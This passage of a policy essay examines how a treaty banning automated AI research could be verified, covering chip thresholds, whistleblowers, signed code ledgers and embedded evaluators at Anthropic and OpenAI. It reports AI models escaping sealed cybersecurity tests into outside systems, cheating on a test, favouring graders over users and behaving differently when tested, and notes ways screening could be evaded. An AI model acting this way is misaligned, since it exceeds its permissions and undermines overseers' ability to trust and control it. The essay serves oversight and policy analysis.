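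For now, the companies hold most of the evidence about how far automation has gone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk report in February 2026 with a section on automated research. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed that section. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A government with only the public report could not have repeated that assessment.

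Negotiators could avoid the definition by limiting the models instead. Scher suggests capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research skill. Inspectors could check these numbers more easily than they could judge a research plan. But the rule would also make models worse at ordinary programming, and it would come too late for capable models that already exist. The test scores are weak evidence too, because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

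### How little a research project needs

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, but developing a useful idea may take very few. Peter Barnett, another of the MIRI drafters, examined the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher, Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. That is one five-hundred-thousandth of the operations in the largest known training run. If each chip sustains 8×10¹⁴ operations a second, eight of them would finish the work in about 43 hours and draw about 11 kW, roughly as much as an electric shower.

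The estimate implies that MIRI's own draft treaty would be harder to enforce. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. A private cluster of 16, which would be legal and cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do 10²¹ operations about 400 times a year. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

But small experiments do not always lead to better large models. Engineers report that many ideas work on a few chips and then disappoint in a full-sized model, and Gundlach and colleagues, whom Scher cites, found that the benefits of several of the most important methods vary with scale. A secret project trying to overtake the leading companies would therefore have to run bigger tests, which are harder to hide. How much bigger is uncertain, because published studies disagree about how much a shortage of chips holds back research.

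AI researchers are also easier to count than microbiologists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and reports a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to progress. A wider count would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. A treaty body could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people, whereas Biopreparat alone employed at least 25,000. But a secret project in a small field also needs fewer people, so there are fewer who might reveal it.

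Automation would remove much of this advantage. If a model can do the research, a violator needs chips and a copy of the model but hardly any scientists. Insiders were decisive in the Soviet case, but an automated AI project might have none. Inspectors would have to watch the model's work instead. Many AI companies already screen what users ask, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons, and could also screen for AI research. But users can disguise a request, and running a model takes few chips, so the screening would have to cover nearly every cluster. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse work that would break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of development but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

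### Safety research as the lawful explanation

An accused government or company would probably say that it was doing safety research. Like biodefence, safety research often requires researchers to produce the danger they want to prevent. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, began a project inside OpenAI in November 2026. One of its questions is whether tests can provoke a model into undermining its own controls. If they can, the researchers will have learned how to cause dangerous behaviour as well as how to recognise it.

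An earlier study by the same two organisations shows how one experiment can be read in opposite ways. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a model tasks, a grader scores the answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as this training continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for. A safety researcher would take this as a warning that training can teach a model to please its grader. A rival company could use the same experiment, code and published result to work out when its own training starts to go wrong, and if it corrected the fault, it would have a better product.

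Under the MIRI draft, diagnosing the fault might be lawful, but repairing it could count as an improved training method. The BWC similarly treats research and development differently, and the American germ factory in Nevada fell between the two. The distinction is also harder to draw at AI companies than at most vaccine makers, because the same firm often builds the most capable model and studies its dangers, sometimes with the same staff.

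AI systems can also escape from tests of dangerous abilities. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. Developers run such tests to learn how much harm a model could do, but a foreign intelligence service that saw only the break-in would have good reason to suspect a weapon. The escape at Sverdlovsk was similarly ambiguous, because it showed that the institute held anthrax but not why.

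An inspectorate would face the same difficulty. To certify that a model cannot do AI research, its staff would have to try hard to make the model do it, probably with extra training. If they succeeded, they would have created a model that the agreement forbids.

Scher's partial answer is to make researchers register their plans in advance. If prohibited work then came to light, either the office had misclassified a registered project or somebody had avoided registration, which would itself be a flagrant breach. Inspectors could prove that someone had evaded registration without having to prove the purpose of the work. The method would fail if staff on a registered safety project quietly passed their results to another team.

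### Checking people and records

The MIRI draft relies heavily on people to detect violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. They would also track these researchers' employment and place auditors in selected organisations, much like the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A researcher's own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but a government with something to hide could use its presence to intimidate the witness.

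Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects. He proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for the whistleblower's family might also help. He also suggests international search warrants and cites the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, although no state has ever requested one.

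Scher and Thiergart of MIRI judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, partly because accomplices may be able to lie undetected. The Soviet case partly supports both views, because Pasechnik's testimony was decisive but came fifteen years after the government created Biopreparat. Baker and colleagues' system also covers only very large projects, so it would miss an eight-chip experiment.

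Employees of American AI companies can speak more freely than Soviet scientists could. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* states that staff may report to government agencies and offers an anonymous internal reporting line. AIWI, a group that urges AI companies to publish such policies, compared the main developers and found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. These policies cover an employer's breaches of company rules or national law. Someone who reported a secret government project to that same government would need much stronger protection.

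Even in an open society, contact with outsiders can cause conflict. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, describes how OpenAI dismissed three employees that October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. The public statements do not settle who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, it would make interviews less useful whatever the reason for the dismissals.

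Written records may be a better source of evidence. AI researchers log their experiments because they need the results later, and their code usually has a history of changes. An inspector with the code and data could often repeat an experiment exactly, whereas a fermenter retains little evidence of last year's batch. Companies could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audits. An AI reviewer could search it and report only suspected breaches, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewer.

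Scher would also require anyone using a large monitored cluster to submit their training code, so that a reviewer could look for methods unknown when the agreement began. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use it on the world's largest data centres without exposing itself. This is one of the more promising ideas in the paper because it works even if inspectors never find the laboratory. It does not help if the hidden site is large enough to train the model.

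Inspectors could also test finished models for progress that the declared research and compute cannot explain. UNSCOM used the same reasoning about Iraq's growth medium, but it knew how much medium a hospital uses. AI researchers have no reliable way to predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

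Scher warns that governments could use several of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. These include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors, and secure offices where staff may not bring personal phones. AI researchers would therefore have to protect their own privacy as well as their employers' secrets.

### What embedded evaluators can see

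In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Leading American developers then signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessment. The agreements that followed are the nearest equivalent to resident inspectors at AI companies.

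Outsiders had already seen some confidential material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations had offered. But evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Testing only the final version would also be a poor way to enforce a research ban, because a finished model reveals little about who or what did the work.

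On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. On 16 November OpenAI announced its own arrangements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations. The Apollo team will stay for four months.

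The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
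| Access | Company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models, for agreed questions, models and periods |
| Conversations | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the protected categories | Only with staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names |
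| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Material it cannot technically provide, security risks and intellectual property, but not data that is merely unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR may say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it makes public |

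In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The table supports his argument, since an employee does not normally need permission to talk to each colleague. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the agreement that such arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions. Apollo at least secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

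OpenAI's other evaluators have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that researchers from Goodfire will study models during training, for debugging as well as safety. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. A research ban would have to classify Goodfire's work, since finding faults in a training run helps make models both safer and better.

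Independence is another difficulty. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria also call for evaluators to be financially independent. METR, an American non-profit, could meet that standard more easily than Accenture, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept its word about an American company.

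None of these evaluators is responsible for checking a research ban, and the terms they work under would make that difficult. An inspector would need to know whether a company had invented a new training method or model design, but Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture and OpenAI may withhold intellectual property. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR and Apollo work inside the companies by agreement.

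The arrangements give some reason for optimism. Anthropic opened its offices and internal systems to METR within about a month of promising to do so, whereas Pfizer admitted Russian visitors in 1994 only under pressure from Washington. A few companies do most of the leading work, so a system of resident inspectors could start with a small staff, which was never possible in biology. The current evaluators could also show whether outsiders can work among researchers for months without leaking secrets.

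### What could follow a proven breach

If violators needed only a few chips and a few days, inspectors could rarely stop an experiment while it was running. They would have to rely on records, former employees or an unexpected improvement in a model, perhaps years later. By then the knowledge might have spread. Inspectors could not destroy a training method the way UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam, because several people would remember it and could write it down in a few pages.

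The drafters therefore rely mainly on deterrence. Each government would have to punish forbidden research by its own citizens, and most scientists and investors would probably avoid work that could lead to prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on the most advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its present level, though he calls the figure speculative. It depends on governments being willing to prosecute, and in a secret state programme the government would be funding the researchers it is supposed to punish.
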